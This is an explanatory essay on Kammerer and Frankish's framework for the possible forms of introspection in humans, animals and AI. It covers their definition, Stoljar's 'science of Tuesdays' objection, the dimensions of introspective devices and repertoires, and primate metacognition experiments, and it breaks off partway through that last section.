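# Kammerer and Frankish on the possible forms of introspection in humans, animals and AI

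## What do Kammerer and Frankish mean by introspection, and is their definition too broad?

Introspection, in the everyday sense, is how people find out what is going on in their own minds, such as that they are bored, want coffee or believe the shop shuts at six. Philosophers and psychologists agree on little beyond that. Some think people have an inner sense with which they monitor their mental states, roughly as they monitor a room by sight. Others think people infer their own mental states from behaviour and circumstances, just as they infer other people's. They also disagree about how accurate introspection is and whether it is one process or several.

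In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) set these disputes aside and asked in what ways a cognitive system, natural or artificial, could represent its own current mental states. A theory of introspection that is false of humans may still describe a mechanism that some other mind could have.

François Kammerer is a researcher at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and Keith Frankish is an honorary professor of philosophy at the University of Sheffield. Both are illusionists about phenomenal consciousness, the supposed property a mental state has when there is something it is like to be in it (the felt hurt of a burn, say). Illusionists hold that no state has this property and that introspection misrepresents some states as having it. A weaker version holds that phenomenal consciousness exists but that introspection gets some of its features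 wrong. In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, Kammerer (2024) says that he prefers the strong version. Illusionism makes both philosophers cautious about defining introspection in general by how it seems to humans, because if it can mislead people that badly about their own minds, how it seems to them is a poor guide. Their definition does not presuppose illusionism, so someone who thinks illusionism is plainly false can still use it.

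The article opened a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, followed by fifteen commentaries from philosophers and cognitive scientists. The issue later came out as a book, *The Landscape of Introspection* (2025).

### The definition

Kammerer and Frankish define introspection as any process by which a cognitive system "represents its own current mental states" in a way that makes the information available for "online behavioural control". The definition sets conditions on what the process is about, what kind of process it is, and what it is for.

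For Kammerer and Frankish, introspection must target the system's own current mental states. Their standard examples are beliefs, desires, perceptions, emotions and moods, but they also include any variants or analogues that researchers studying humans, robots or aliens might have reason to posit. Long-standing beliefs and stored memories count as current even when not in use. One of the commentaries, *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (2023), describes a case in which "own" has no clear application. It imagines a mind spread over many bodies, modelled on one in Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, that is neither definitely one subject nor definitely many. Some of the communication within this mind would be neither clearly introspection nor clearly conversation.

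Kammerer and Frankish require an introspecting system to represent states that are in fact mental, but it need not represent them as mental. Philosophers call this a *de re* reading of the requirement. A device that sorted its owner's moods into "type 1" and "type 2" would meet it, even with no concept of a mood. On a *de dicto* reading, only a system with some concept of the mental could introspect, which would rule out many animals and machines before anyone had studied them.

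The process must also be representational, in whatever sense of that word the reader prefers. Inner-sense theories meet this condition easily, and so do transparency theories, which hold that people learn what they believe by looking outward (to find out whether I think it is raining, I check the window). Acquaintance is harder to fit, because some philosophers describe it as a direct grasp of one's own experience without any representation. Kammerer and Frankish allow it as a limit case, if "representation" is understood broadly enough.

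"Online behavioural control" means the regulation of what the system is doing now. Kammerer and Frankish describe two ways a creature can use information about its states. It can share or withhold the information to affect others, or it can regulate how those states affect its own behaviour, as when a person notices a strong temptation to overeat or start an argument and takes steps to avoid giving in. The information only needs to be available for such use. A meditator may never act on what they learn, and a person may store self-knowledge and act on it a week later. Kammerer and Frankish also assume that the information is available to the whole system for reasoning and planning, not just to a subsystem. This assumption is important, but it appears in their notes on the definition rather than in its wording.

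The definition does not require the process to be private, authoritative, conscious or free of inference, as philosophers usually do. Inference from one's own behaviour therefore counts. Someone who notices that she has been slamming cupboard doors and concludes that she is angry has introspected, so long as she reaches the conclusion in time for it to affect what she does next. Several serious theories hold that human self-knowledge comes largely from this kind of inference, in which people apply to themselves their theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Many philosophers would refuse to call this introspection, but a definition that excluded it would settle that debate by stipulation.

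Kammerer and Frankish say that a scientist who forms beliefs about her own mind by applying a scientific theory to behavioural data or brain images is not introspecting, because with present technology the method would not usually supply information that she could use for online control. This exclusion depends entirely on timing. Someone who concludes that she is angry because she is slamming cupboards is also making an inference, from evidence that anyone in the kitchen could have used, but she gets the information sooner. If a scanner detected the scientist's anger and warned her before she answered an email, that difference would seem to disappear.

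In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) adapt the definition by replacing "mental states" with the more neutral "internal states". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the objection that a model could meet the definition just by reading its own transcripts. This would require no privileged access, meaning no advantage over an outsider with the same evidence.

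### Why ask the question

Kammerer and Frankish give four reasons for the project, in increasing order of importance. The question is interesting in itself, and nobody had asked it systematically. The project also offers a way to use the existing theories of human introspection. Most of these contradict one another, so they cannot all be true of humans, but each may describe a way some mind could introspect. A common framework would also make it easier to see where the theories really differ.

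The third reason is that other forms of introspection are hard to imagine. We know that perception can take strange forms because snakes sense infrared, bats echolocate, and pigeons and sharks detect magnetic fields. We have no such familiar examples for introspection, so it is easy to assume that the human way is the only way. Thinking through alternatives should help to separate the features introspection must have from those it merely happens to have in humans. It also raises the question of why natural selection produced the human mechanisms if others could have done the same job.

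Kammerer and Frankish give most weight to a practical reason. People share the planet with animals whose minds they have tended to underrate, and with other people whose minds work in atypical ways, and they will increasingly live among artificial minds and perhaps technologically enhanced ones. Kammerer and Frankish compare their project to that of Stuart Bartlett and Michael Wong, who coined the word "lyfe" for a category that includes both life on Earth and life as we don't know it. Astrobiologists need some idea of what they are looking for before they look. The comparison explains why the definition of introspection is so loose. A definition of life based on terrestrial biochemistry would be no use to someone searching elsewhere.

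### Can anyone narrow the range in advance?

One might think that philosophical reflection alone can rule out many of these supposed possibilities. Kammerer and Frankish construct two arguments to that effect and reject both. They call one the argument from phenomenality:

1. A system can introspect only if it has genuine mental states to introspect.
2. A system has genuine mental states only if it has phenomenally conscious ones.
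3. Introspection presents phenomenally conscious states to their owner as they really are.
4. So any system that introspects has its phenomenally conscious states presented to it as they really are.

If mentality requires phenomenal consciousness and introspection reveals experience as it really is, then no introspecting system could lack the idea of phenomenal experience or apply it wrongly. Kammerer and Frankish, as illusionists, reject the first claim, and they point out that many other philosophers do too. They think the second is even less plausible, since many philosophers with no sympathy for illusionism deny it.

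Their other replies do not depend on illusionism. Even if all the premises are true, they say, we can call a state "mental*" if it works like a mental state but is not phenomenal, and define "introspection*" as introspection whose targets may be either mental or mental*. Anyone persuaded by the argument can then read "introspection" as "introspection*" throughout the article, and the enquiry goes on much as before. This seems right if the aim is to understand how systems keep track of themselves. But a reader who cares about introspection because it seems to give access to conscious experience will feel that the substitution leaves out the interesting part.

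The last reply is more fundamental. Most people accept that a creature could have conscious experiences without being able to form representations of them. If so, the "introspection" that reveals every experience as it is must be an immediate awareness built into the experience itself, which the creature need not be able to use. Kammerer and Frankish imagine a "qualiablind" creature that has phenomenal states and is immediately aware of them, yet cannot form judgements about them and does not behave any differently because of them. The argument from phenomenality cannot rule out such a creature. It is therefore not about the representational, behaviour-guiding process that the article set out to map, and it places no limit on the forms that process could take.

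The argument from transcendental subjectivity has its roots in Kant, who held that the "I think" must be able to accompany all of a subject's representations if they are to be that subject's at all. It runs:

1. A system can introspect only if it has genuine mental states to introspect.
2. A system has genuine mental states only if it can judge of them, "These are my thoughts".
3. To make that judgement it needs the concept of a self and the concept of a thought.
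4. So any system that introspects can apply both concepts in introspection.

This would exclude every device whose output is more like a sensation than a judgement, and every device that uses other concepts. In effect, it brings back the *de dicto* reading of the target condition. Kammerer and Frankish answer with the same substitution, using "introspection**" to cover states that work like mental states in creatures without these concepts. They could have added that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. A system might have the concepts of self and thought, and be able to apply them on reflection, even if the mechanism that monitors its moods from minute to minute uses neither.

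Kammerer and Frankish suspect that any argument of this type will establish at most a point about how the word "introspection" is used. They are not analysing the ordinary or the philosophical concept of introspection, so a proof that their usage departs from either would not trouble them. Critics could still object that what they have defined is not worth a research programme.

### Stoljar's objection

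In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, the philosopher Daniel Stoljar argues that Kammerer and Frankish's definition is too broad to build a research programme on, though he does not object to liberal definitions as such. He calls the project a "science of Tuesdays", after the title of a review by Jerry Fodor. Things that happen on Tuesdays do not form a natural class, a group whose members have enough in common that studying some of them teaches you about the rest.

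One critic of Kammerer and Frankish's definition of introspection parodies it by replacing a system's own mental states with local restaurants. "Bistrospection" is a process by which a cognitive system represents local restaurants in a way that makes the information available for online behavioural control. He imagines two philosophers who propose to study its possible forms without being human-centred, and who add that the system need not represent the restaurants as restaurants. Aliens who land outside an Indian restaurant and take it for a rival group's fuel cache would then be bistrospecting, and so would a man looking up "restaurants near me" on his phone. The critic argues that studying these two cases together would teach us nothing, except perhaps what is true of representation in general, which is a different subject.

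Stoljar also objects to the exclusion of the scientist. Jonas Salk tested his polio vaccine on himself, and presumably formed beliefs about his own physical condition from the evidence and acted on them. A counterpart who did the same for his own unconscious mental states would count as introspecting under the definition as written. Stoljar says he is baffled by the appeal to present technology, since Kammerer and Frankish urge readers to look beyond such limits, and he notes that the word "usually" doesn't exclude unusual cases.

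Stoljar's remedy is to add two words to the definition, so that introspection is a *distinctive* process by which a system represents its own current *conscious* mental states. He keeps the functional condition. A process is distinctive if it differs from the kinds of perception and inference that we use to learn about the conscious states of others. He uses "conscious" in some ordinary sense in which even illusionists agree that some mental states are conscious and others are not. The new definition excludes the scientist and Salk's counterpart, since they study themselves as they might study anyone. It also makes it a substantive question whether a given creature introspects, and Gilbert Ryle, for one, would have said that humans do not. Researchers could still study possible forms of introspection, because different minds might have different distinctive processes, but theory of mind would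 no longer be one of those forms. On the broad definition, a system's theory of mind counts as introspection when applied to the system itself but not when applied to others, which Stoljar finds a curious way to classify it.

The special issue closes with a reply in which Kammerer and Frankish revise and extend their proposal, according to the publisher's description at Schweitzer Online. The original article already contains material for a partial defence.

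The functional condition alone does not pick out a natural class, because Stoljar's parody includes the same condition and is still absurd. Function and target together do better. A diner who represents her own temptation to order a third dessert, unlike one who represents a restaurant across the street, is representing one of the causes of the behaviour she is trying to control. Any system that does this has to get information out of the states driving its behaviour, quickly enough to be useful and without using too many resources. All such systems share this engineering problem, whereas the aliens and the man with the phone have no such problem in common.

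A shared problem may have many unrelated solutions, but Kammerer and Frankish later restrict their study to the "interesting" regions of the space of possible forms of introspection. To a first approximation, these are the regions containing forms that do the job efficiently. Pressure towards efficiency makes unrelated things resemble one another, as the eyes of octopuses and humans do. If one changes "restaurants" to "food" in the parody, it describes something close to foraging, which biologists usefully study in bees, birds and fish. So the form of the definition is fine, and the trouble with bistrospection is that very few kinds of mind need to track restaurants.

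Whether the possible forms of introspection make up a natural class is an open question, and Kammerer and Frankish concede a good deal here. They say that efficiency is relative to the system, since information that helps one creature control itself might be useless to another. They also say that most possible minds would have no use for introspection at all, and that it will be hard to generalise about what works even among sophisticated minds. Stoljar would be right if every such mind turned out to have its own efficient form, with nothing in common between them, and wrong if the efficient forms cluster. Finding out which is true will take investigation. Stoljar wants the definition itself to pick out a natural class, which seems too much to ask, since enquiry often starts from a rough grouping and finds out later whether its members belong together. His objection does show that the definition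 doesn't guarantee that they will in this case.

He is right about Salk, because the state of technology in 2023 cannot set the boundary of a concept meant for all possible minds. It would be better to count the scientist as introspecting whenever her information arrives in time for her to use it. Kammerer and Frankish already partly accept this, since they later suggest that prostheses coupled to the brain might enrich people's introspective capacities.

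*Missing the Subject*, a later critique of claims about language models, makes the related charge that the definition does not distinguish introspection from self-regulation in many systems that plainly do not introspect. When the eyes move, for instance, the brain uses a copy of the motor command to keep the world from seeming to jump. If a motor command counts as a mental state on Kammerer and Frankish's generous reading, this process meets all three of their conditions. Their assumption that introspective information is available to the whole system would exclude it, so the definition should include that assumption as a fourth condition.

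Stoljar's own definition has problems that he does not address. The word "distinctive" defines a process only by what it is not, and things that have only an absence in common seldom make a natural class. He gives the example of a "Russellian" mind, which is directly acquainted with its own conscious states. Learning how such a mind worked would tell us little about one that used an internal scanner, so the Tuesday objection applies to his narrower project too, if less badly. His definition also requires the states to be conscious, so anyone studying octopuses or robots must decide which of their states are conscious before asking whether they introspect, and the first question is harder. The broad definition lets researchers study introspection without settling that question first. Since whatever satisfies Stoljar's definition also satisfies the broad one, they can still pick out the distinctive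 processes as they find them.

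## In what ways could one introspective system differ from another?

Kammerer and Frankish approach this question by considering how an engineer might add introspection to a "minimal mind". This mind has senses, can act, and shares a physical and social world with others of its kind. It has first-order states such as perceptions, beliefs and desires, but no introspection. It can want the berries on the far bank of a river and believe that the river is too deep to cross, but it cannot notice how badly it wants the berries or how unsure it is about the river. The engineer would face a series of design choices, and introspective systems could differ on each one.

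Someone designing an introspective creature would, at a minimum, have to install an introspective device, a mechanism that takes in information about the creature's mental states and produces representations of them. She would also have to choose the device's repertoire, meaning the distinctions it can draw among those states and the descriptions it can give of them. If she installed several devices, she would have to decide how much they should work together.

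### Devices

A device can depend more or less directly on the states it represents. A mercury thermometer represents temperature directly, because the heat itself makes the mercury expand. A weather app represents it indirectly, through a long chain of measurement and processing. In the creature, fear itself might trigger a direct device. An indirect one might detect that the creature is trembling and backing away, and infer that it is afraid.

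Introspective systems can differ in how conceptual their output is. States like sensations are at the nonconceptual end. They vary continuously, have no parts to rearrange and have no logical links to the creature's beliefs. Full beliefs are at the conceptual end. Someone who believes that she is afraid of the dog can use the same concepts to think that the dog is afraid of her, and can infer that she should walk home another way. Kammerer and Frankish concede that this dimension combines several properties that could occur separately. For example, a belief that had no influence on the creature's other beliefs would fall somewhere in the middle.

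A device is flexible to the extent that the rest of the mind can directly change how it works. People's grasp of social norms is flexible, since someone who moves abroad can learn new norms and switch back on visits home. The way vision represents size and colour is inflexible, which is why many illusions persist after you know about them. A creature might also have partial control, choosing when to introspect and which states to look at but unable to change how the device operates.

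Introspective devices could also differ in accuracy, speed, resource use and what the wider system does with their output. Kammerer and Frankish chose three dimensions so that they could draw a diagram, and they encourage others to draw different ones.

### Where the theories of human introspection fall

Each theory of human introspection should have a place in the diagram, even if it is false of humans. Kammerer and Frankish describe the theories in ways that suggest roughly these positions:

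| Theory | How a person learns her own state | Directness | Output | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner sense | An internal monitor picks up the state, much as a sense organ would | Direct | Nonconceptual | Low |
| Conceptualised inner sense | The monitor's output already classifies the state, say as anger | Direct | Conceptual | Fairly low |
| Theory-laden inner sense | The monitor classifies the state using a theory she has learned | Direct | Conceptual | High |
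| Transparency | She considers whether it is raining and moves from "it is raining" to "I believe it is raining" | Debatable | Conceptual | Debatable |
| Theory of mind, personal level | She interprets herself as she would interpret someone else | Indirect | Conceptual | High |
| Theory of mind, subpersonal | A specialised module does the interpreting, outside her control | Either | Conceptual | Low |

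Kammerer and Frankish allow that people will disagree about exactly how direct some forms of introspection are. On the transparency theory, for example, people follow the rule "If P, then believe that you believe that P". A person can follow the rule only if they take P to be true, so it gives the right answer about the belief even when P is false. The process is very direct in that the belief that it is raining leads straight to a belief about that belief, but indirect in that the person has attended only to the weather.

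The subpersonal version of theory of mind can be direct or indirect because its defenders disagree about the module's input. The module might receive internal information about the person's mental states, or it might have to infer them from her behaviour, as an observer would.

Kammerer and Frankish give acquaintance, the limit case of their definition of introspection, a question mark in their diagram. On this view, nothing comes between people and their experiences, so there is no mechanism that could be flexible or inflexible, and it is unclear what would count as the output.

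### Empty regions

Kammerer and Frankish also mark some regions of the diagram that no theory of human introspection occupies. They start from the idea that people can literally see that a friend is angry, without inferring it, and imagine a creature that perceives its own mind in this way. The creature cannot detect its emotions from the inside. Instead, a subpersonal system monitors its behaviour and social interactions for signs of emotion and produces a corresponding colour experience. When the creature raises its voice, gestures rapidly and frightens others, it has a visual experience of red. Signs of sadness make it see blue, and signs of bitterness make it see yellow.

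This device is indirect but nonconceptual, a combination missing from the table above. The colours are fixed in its inflexible form, but in a more flexible form the creature could learn new shades for new or finer-grained emotions. Both forms would have drawbacks. For example, the creature would sometimes have trouble picking ripe fruit, and it would learn of its anger only after starting to shout, though perhaps still in time to stop.

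Another empty region of the diagram corresponds to a very flexible inner sense. It would monitor mental states directly and produce nonconceptual output, but training and attention would change which patterns it picks up. Kammerer and Frankish think some forms of meditation may come close. They add that drawing a separate diagram for each type of mental state would reveal more gaps, since some theories are meant to explain how we know our beliefs and explain little about how we know our pains.

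### Repertoires

Two introspective devices could work in the same way and still represent mental states very differently. Kammerer and Frankish distinguish between grouping states and characterising them. A device groups states when it treats some of them as alike and others as different, even if it only labels them "this type" and "that type". It characterises them when it represents them as being something in particular. For example, two devices might both separate moods from all other states, but one might represent them as moods and the other as a kind of perception. The second device would be wrong, but Kammerer and Frankish allow that some such errors could be useful to the creature that makes them.

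As a first guide to the possible repertoires, Kammerer and Frankish list five features that human introspection supposedly uses. The first is direction of fit, which separates states that represent how things are, such as beliefs, from states that represent how things are to be made, such as desires. The second is the difference between perceptual states, such as seeing the rain, and cognitive ones, such as supposing that it will stop. The third is intentionality, or being about something in a way that can be correct or incorrect. The fourth is relationality, or consisting at least partly in a relation to something. Noticing a burglar is relational because, unlike believing in one, it requires a burglar to be there. The fifth is phenomenality, the supposed "what it is like" of an experience.

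A repertoire might use each feature to group states, to characterise them, for both or for neither. If these choices were independent, just five features would give 1,024 possible repertoires. But the choices are not quite independent of each other or of the device, since a device with nonconceptual output can characterise very little. As illusionists, Kammerer and Frankish think humans characterise some states as phenomenal but doubt that this matches any real grouping.

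Other minds might introspect features of their mental states that humans don't. Mental arithmetic takes more energy than daydreaming, and a creature could have a mechanism that tracked how much energy each state used, much as a computer tracks how much memory it is using. A creature could also introspect when and how it acquired a belief, as a computer records when a file was last changed. This would sometimes be useful. Someone who discovered that a colleague had been lying to her since Easter could pick out every belief she had formed on his word since then, instead of having to reconstruct them as best she can.

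Kammerer and Frankish also sketch three creatures whose repertoires are nothing like ours:

- A *phenomenalist* characterises all its states as phenomenal, each with its own primitive quality, as different from the others as red is from green for us. It can learn by experience that state X tends to come before state Y, but introspection itself tells it nothing more than that it is in X.
- A *neuralist* characterises its states in the terms of neuroscience, such as dopamine levels and the firing rates of particular pathways. The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Churchland, who thinks humans could learn to introspect in this way.
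- A *controller* characterises its states only as capacities to control things in the world. Where a human would introspect a belief about the PIN of her bank card, a controller introspects that it can withdraw money. Faced with an aggressive stranger, it notices that it can no longer walk straight or talk back but can still run away.

Kammerer and Frankish leave it open whether any of these would be an efficient way to introspect. The phenomenalist would have to learn by trial and error which of its qualities signalled trouble. The neuralist would have plenty of accurate information, but knowing its dopamine level wouldn't help it control itself until it knew what that level would make it do. The controller seems better off because it learns immediately what it can and cannot do, but it doesn't learn why. Fear and a sprained ankle would both take away its capacity to walk straight, and if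 the device gave the same output for both, the controller wouldn't know whether to calm down or rest its ankle. It would also be introspecting only in the case of fear, because a sprained ankle isn't a mental state.

### Unity

Kammerer and Frankish place introspective systems on a scale from a single introspective device with a small repertoire to many uncoordinated devices with diverse repertoires. Most theorists have placed humans near the unified end, but some think human introspection is a collection of separate processes, or even a radically disunified one.

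Kammerer and Frankish write a possible form of introspection as u{DᵢRⱼ, Dᵢ′Rⱼ′, ...}, where each D is a device, each R is the repertoire of the device beside it, and u measures the unity among the devices. Suppose the berry-loving creature has two devices. D₁ is direct, nonconceptual and inflexible, and its repertoire R₁ separates hunger, thirst and tiredness as three different feelings, without characterising them. D₂ is indirect, conceptual and flexible. It interprets the creature's behaviour, and its repertoire R₂ contains anger, fear, belief and desire. The whole system is u{D₁R₁, D₂R₂}.

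The creature snaps at a companion. D₂ yields the belief that it is angry with the companion, while D₁ produces the feeling of hunger. If the devices run separately, each affects behaviour in its own way, and the creature may keep quarrelling while it looks for food. If the engineer adds a workspace that combines their outputs before passing them on, the creature might realise that it is irritable because it is hungry, and eat first. The devices and repertoires are the same in both cases, and only u has changed. If the engineer also added hunger to R₂, the devices could contradict each other. For instance, if the creature was too upset to eat, D₂ could infer that it wasn't hungry.

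The example also shows why it would be better to let u stand for coordination alone. Kammerer and Frankish's scale of unity depends on the number of devices, their variety and how well they are coordinated. The list inside the brackets already gives the number and variety, so u adds information only about coordination. Combining all three in a single number also leaves it unclear whether two well-coordinated devices are more or less unified than one device with a wide-ranging repertoire.

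Using the notation also requires knowing which devices belong to one mind, and this is unclear in the case that Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson describe in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*. A computer called Aleph orbits a planet and is in constant contact with 200 robots on the surface. When twenty of them look at a field of flowers, sixteen represent it as 50% blue and four as 70% blue. Aleph might adopt the majority figure or take the weighted average, 54%, and send the result back for the robots to combine with their own estimates. If the links carry little information, there are 201 minds exchanging messages, but if they carry enough information fast enough, there is one mind in 201 places. Schwitzgebel and Nelson are interested in the cases in between.

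Suppose Aleph tracks how one robot, A3, represents the flowers. This process has a place on all three dimensions, since it can be direct or inferential, conceptual or nonconceptual, and flexible or inflexible. But these dimensions don't settle whether Aleph is introspecting or monitoring another mind, so Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest an extra one, running from processes that target one's own mind to processes that target another's. They also describe a mind made of smaller minds, which could introspect by having its members talk to one another.

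One could object that minds always come in whole numbers, so that at some exact point one more bit of connection turns 201 minds into one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) find this implausible because sharp boundaries of that kind are rare in nature, and in *When Counting Conscious Subjects* they defend the general claim that the number of conscious subjects need not be a determinate whole number. If they are right, the new dimension differs in kind from the other three, because it describes where the device sits rather than the device itself. Aleph's mechanism for tracking A3 could stay exactly the same while connections elsewhere in the system increased and A3 gradually became part of Aleph's own mind.

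### Which regions are interesting?

Most of this space is probably useless. Kammerer and Frankish call the regions with efficient forms of introspection interesting, and these regions will differ from one creature to another. A creature that often runs short of energy could use a report on how much energy each thought uses, but the same report would only distract a creature with plenty to eat. Coordination may also be more useful to some systems than to others, and Kammerer and Frankish suggest that some artificial systems would do better with many separate monitors.

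Kammerer and Frankish also say that a region may be more interesting the further it is from human introspection. This standard differs from efficiency, since a strange form of introspection may teach us a great deal without being especially good for its owner, and an efficient one may be dull because it is just like ours. It would be clearer to use "interesting" only for efficiency and to say separately which discoveries would surprise us.

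One way to look for efficient forms of introspection is to take a model of a real introspective system and vary it, for example by adding a device or changing a repertoire. Another is to start from the first-order states. Kammerer and Frankish suggest looking for patterns in these states that are easy to detect, easy to modify and highly predictive of what the system will do. The requirement that they be easy to modify distinguishes this search from ordinary cognitive science. A pattern that explains behaviour but can't be changed may still interest a psychologist, but it is much less useful to a creature trying to control itself. Kammerer and Frankish see no reason to assume that human introspection already tracks all the good patterns, since neither evolution nor culture always finds the best solution.

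Atypical human minds are an obvious place to look for other forms of introspection. Some writers even claim that schizophrenia, or depersonalisation disorder (in which people feel detached from themselves), reveals features of experience that are normally hidden. Billon (2023), in *Introspection in the Disordered Mind and the Superintrospectionitis Thesis*, argues against them by comparing the mind to a radio. Disconnecting a wire at random may well remove a function, but it is very unlikely to improve reception. Minds are finely tuned too, partly for introspection, so if a mental disorder involves a harmful dysfunction, as Billon assumes, it is very unlikely to make introspection better. People might improve later by compensating, as some people who lose their sight early come to hear better, but the writers Billon criticises claim that the improvement comes with the earliest symptoms.

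The argument works well if part of introspection's function is to reveal hidden features of experience. On Kammerer and Frankish's account, its function is control, and a good control system may leave things out or even distort them. A disorder could therefore make introspection less useful but in some respect more revealing, just as disconnecting a radio's noise filter makes the radio worse but lets you hear the interference the filter was hiding. This is only a possibility, and it gives no reason to think that either condition has this effect.

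### Can one map hold theories, models and mechanisms?

The map is meant to let researchers compare accounts of introspection from different fields. In *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, Dołęga tested it on two formal models outside the usual list of philosophical accounts.

One of them applies signal detection theory to introspection. Engineers developed the theory for radar, and psychologists later used it to study perception. An observer has to decide whether an internal response came from a signal or from noise. Both produce varying responses, which are usually assumed to follow normal distributions of equal width. The distance between the means, d′, measures how sensitive the observer is. The observer sets a criterion, c, and reports a signal whenever the response exceeds it. The philosopher Jorge Morales proposes that introspection works the same way, with the intensity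 of an experience in place of the strength of a stimulus.

Suppose that d′ for a mild pain is 2 standard deviations and that c lies halfway between the means. The person will then report the pain on about 84% of the occasions when she has it and on 16% of those when she doesn't. If she becomes more cautious and raises c by half a standard deviation, her false reports fall to about 7%, but she reports only 69% of the real pains.

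Dołęga finds that this model cannot be placed definitely on the map. It looks direct if you focus on the response, which depends on the experience itself, but indirect if you focus on the judgement, which is a kind of inference. Its output seems conceptual, since the person judges that her experience belongs to a certain class, but perhaps she only sorts it into one of two bins, which Kammerer and Frankish say a device can do without characterising anything. The model seems fairly flexible, because the person can direct it at any experience and move the criterion.

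The other model is a pair of neural networks. The first learns a task, such as detecting a faint stimulus. The second compares the first network's input with its output and bets high or low on whether the answer was right. Dołęga classes the model as conceptual, because a bet expresses something like a degree of belief, and as inflexible, because the connections between the networks are fixed. He also calls it indirect, because the part that bets has access only to the comparison, not to the first network's states.

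That last verdict is doubtful, because the second network reads its information straight from the first and never has to observe what the system does in the world. It is very direct compared with a creature that learns of its anger from other people's faces. "Direct" can mean that little processing lies between a state and its representation, or that the information never leaves the mind on the way. These can vary independently, since a device could do a great deal of processing entirely on the inside, or very little processing on evidence that anyone could see.

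Dołęga concludes that a formal model will usually fill a fuzzy region of the map, because many devices could implement it. *A Framework for Self-Representational Capacities?* questions the map on more general grounds. It distinguishes real-world systems, models of them, and the frameworks within which people build models, and doubts that a map as ambitious as Kammerer and Frankish's is feasible. The distinction matters because a mark on their diagram might stand for a mechanism in an octopus, a theory about humans or a design that nobody has built. An octopus's mechanism works in some definite way, even if we don't know what it is, but a theory may leave open how flexible introspection is. Two theories could then sit far apart on the diagram because they conflict, or because one of them is vague and someone placed it arbitrarily.

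This counts against using the diagram to measure how far apart theories are. It is still useful as a list of questions to ask about a theory. Dołęga's exercise, for example, uncovered an ambiguity in the signal detection model that its defenders now have to resolve. He thinks more dimensions would reduce the fuzziness, and suggests reliability, how much introspection distorts its targets, and how aware people are that they are introspecting. Another commentator proposes looking at the route a system takes to a representation of its own state, which might be selective, cumulative or predictive. These additions are all reasonable, but none would settle where to put the pair of networks. That would require splitting directness in two.

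## How could introspection be found in animals that cannot speak?

Suppose two people look at the same painting, and one reports a vivid experience while the other reports a dull one. Their perceptions may differ, they may introspect similar perceptions differently, or one of them may use the word "vivid" more readily. Kammerer and Frankish call these pre-introspective, introspective and post-introspective factors. All three shape every report, so several theories of introspection fit the same reports.

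Researchers can partly solve this problem in people by giving them a first-order task, such as a perceptual one, and asking about their experience while they do it. If people's reports differ but their scores don't, the difference probably arises after perception, though it might still lie in how they use words. Comparing the same person's reports before and after meditation training would help rule this out, since her vocabulary and background beliefs should stay roughly the same.

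Animals can't describe their states or follow spoken instructions. We also know that people introspect in some way, whereas an animal's behaviour may not depend on introspection at all. A horse that stops at a stream, unsure how deep the water is, may or may not have noticed its own uncertainty.

### From other minds to one's own

Psychologists have studied since the late 1970s whether chimpanzees understand the mental states of others. Kammerer and Frankish take the evidence to indicate that chimpanzees can represent factive states, which involve an actual situation or a present object, such as seeing a grape or knowing where it is. The evidence also suggested that chimpanzees could not represent false beliefs, or desires for absent things. They add in a footnote that more recent work points the other way in certain settings, with great apes anticipating where someone with a false belief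 about an object's location would search for it. An ape might do this without any idea of belief, by expecting people to search where they last saw things. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* lists whether animals understand others' mental states among the questions that still have no widely accepted answer.

If the older picture is right, a chimpanzee that applied this ability to itself would have an introspective repertoire unlike ours. It would represent its mental states as relations to things, but not as having content that could be false. It could represent that it knows, or doesn't know, which box holds the grape. If it opened the box where it expected the grape and found it empty, it could register that it doesn't know where the grape is, but not that it had been wrong.

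Nobody has shown that chimpanzees apply their theory of mind to themselves. The experiments test whether an ape can predict what another individual will do, and the ape can often work this out from where the other is looking. An ape can't see its own face, so a mechanism that relied on such cues would need a new source of information to work on the ape itself. Even if humans apply their theory of mind to themselves, apes might be able to apply theirs only to others.

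One experiment seems to show chimpanzees doubting their own judgement. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe how chimpanzees looked at two rewards through windows in two boxes and chose the larger. The experimenters then turned the boxes to show a second view, through lenses that could make the rewards look bigger or smaller. When the second view conflicted with their choice, the chimpanzees peeked in from above before choosing again. Five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds didn't. The chimpanzees may have realised that they might have been mistaken, or the conflicting evidence about which reward was bigger may have been enough to make them look again.

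### Betting on one's own performance

Research on metacognition, the monitoring or control of one's own cognitive processes, tests self-monitoring more directly. In an early experiment, rhesus monkeys had to classify boxes of pixels as dense or sparse and could skip any trial. They skipped the hardest trials, but perhaps only because they had learned that boxes of medium density rarely led to a reward.

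Englund and Beran's *Studies of Primate Metacognition are Relevant to Determining What Form Introspection Could* describes a later version designed to prevent such learning. The monkeys got no feedback until the end of a block of trials, when they received all the rewards and then all the penalties. They could hardly tell which answer had earned which result, yet they still skipped trials selectively. They sometimes skipped densities they were good at classifying and attempted ones they were bad at. Englund and Beran argue that the monkeys must have relied on how difficult the trials seemed to them, because relying on past rewards would not have led to these mistakes.

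In *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026) tested whether monkeys can judge in advance how well they will do. Four macaques began each trial by choosing between two patches of moving dots. They then indicated whether most of the dots in the chosen patch were moving left or right, and could earn juice for a correct answer.

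- In the white patch, between 3% and 75% of the dots moved together, so the task ranged from almost impossible to easy. A correct answer always earned juice.
- In the blue patch, all the dots moved together, so the monkey could hardly go wrong. But the number of dots, from 10 to 90, set the chance that a correct answer would earn juice, from 10% to 90%.

A monkey that gets 70% of white patches right at a certain difficulty should therefore prefer a white patch of that difficulty to a blue patch with 50 dots, but not to a blue patch with 90. The researchers rotated the chosen patch by 90 degrees before the second stage, so the monkey could judge the difficulty when choosing but couldn't yet work out the answer.

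Over 48 sessions, the monkeys chose the white patch more often when its motion was clearer and when the blue patch offered worse odds. They gave less weight to their own chances of success than to the odds on the blue patch, whereas 23 human participants weighed the two about equally. One monkey's choices showed the expected effect of difficulty only when the researchers left out the hardest trials.

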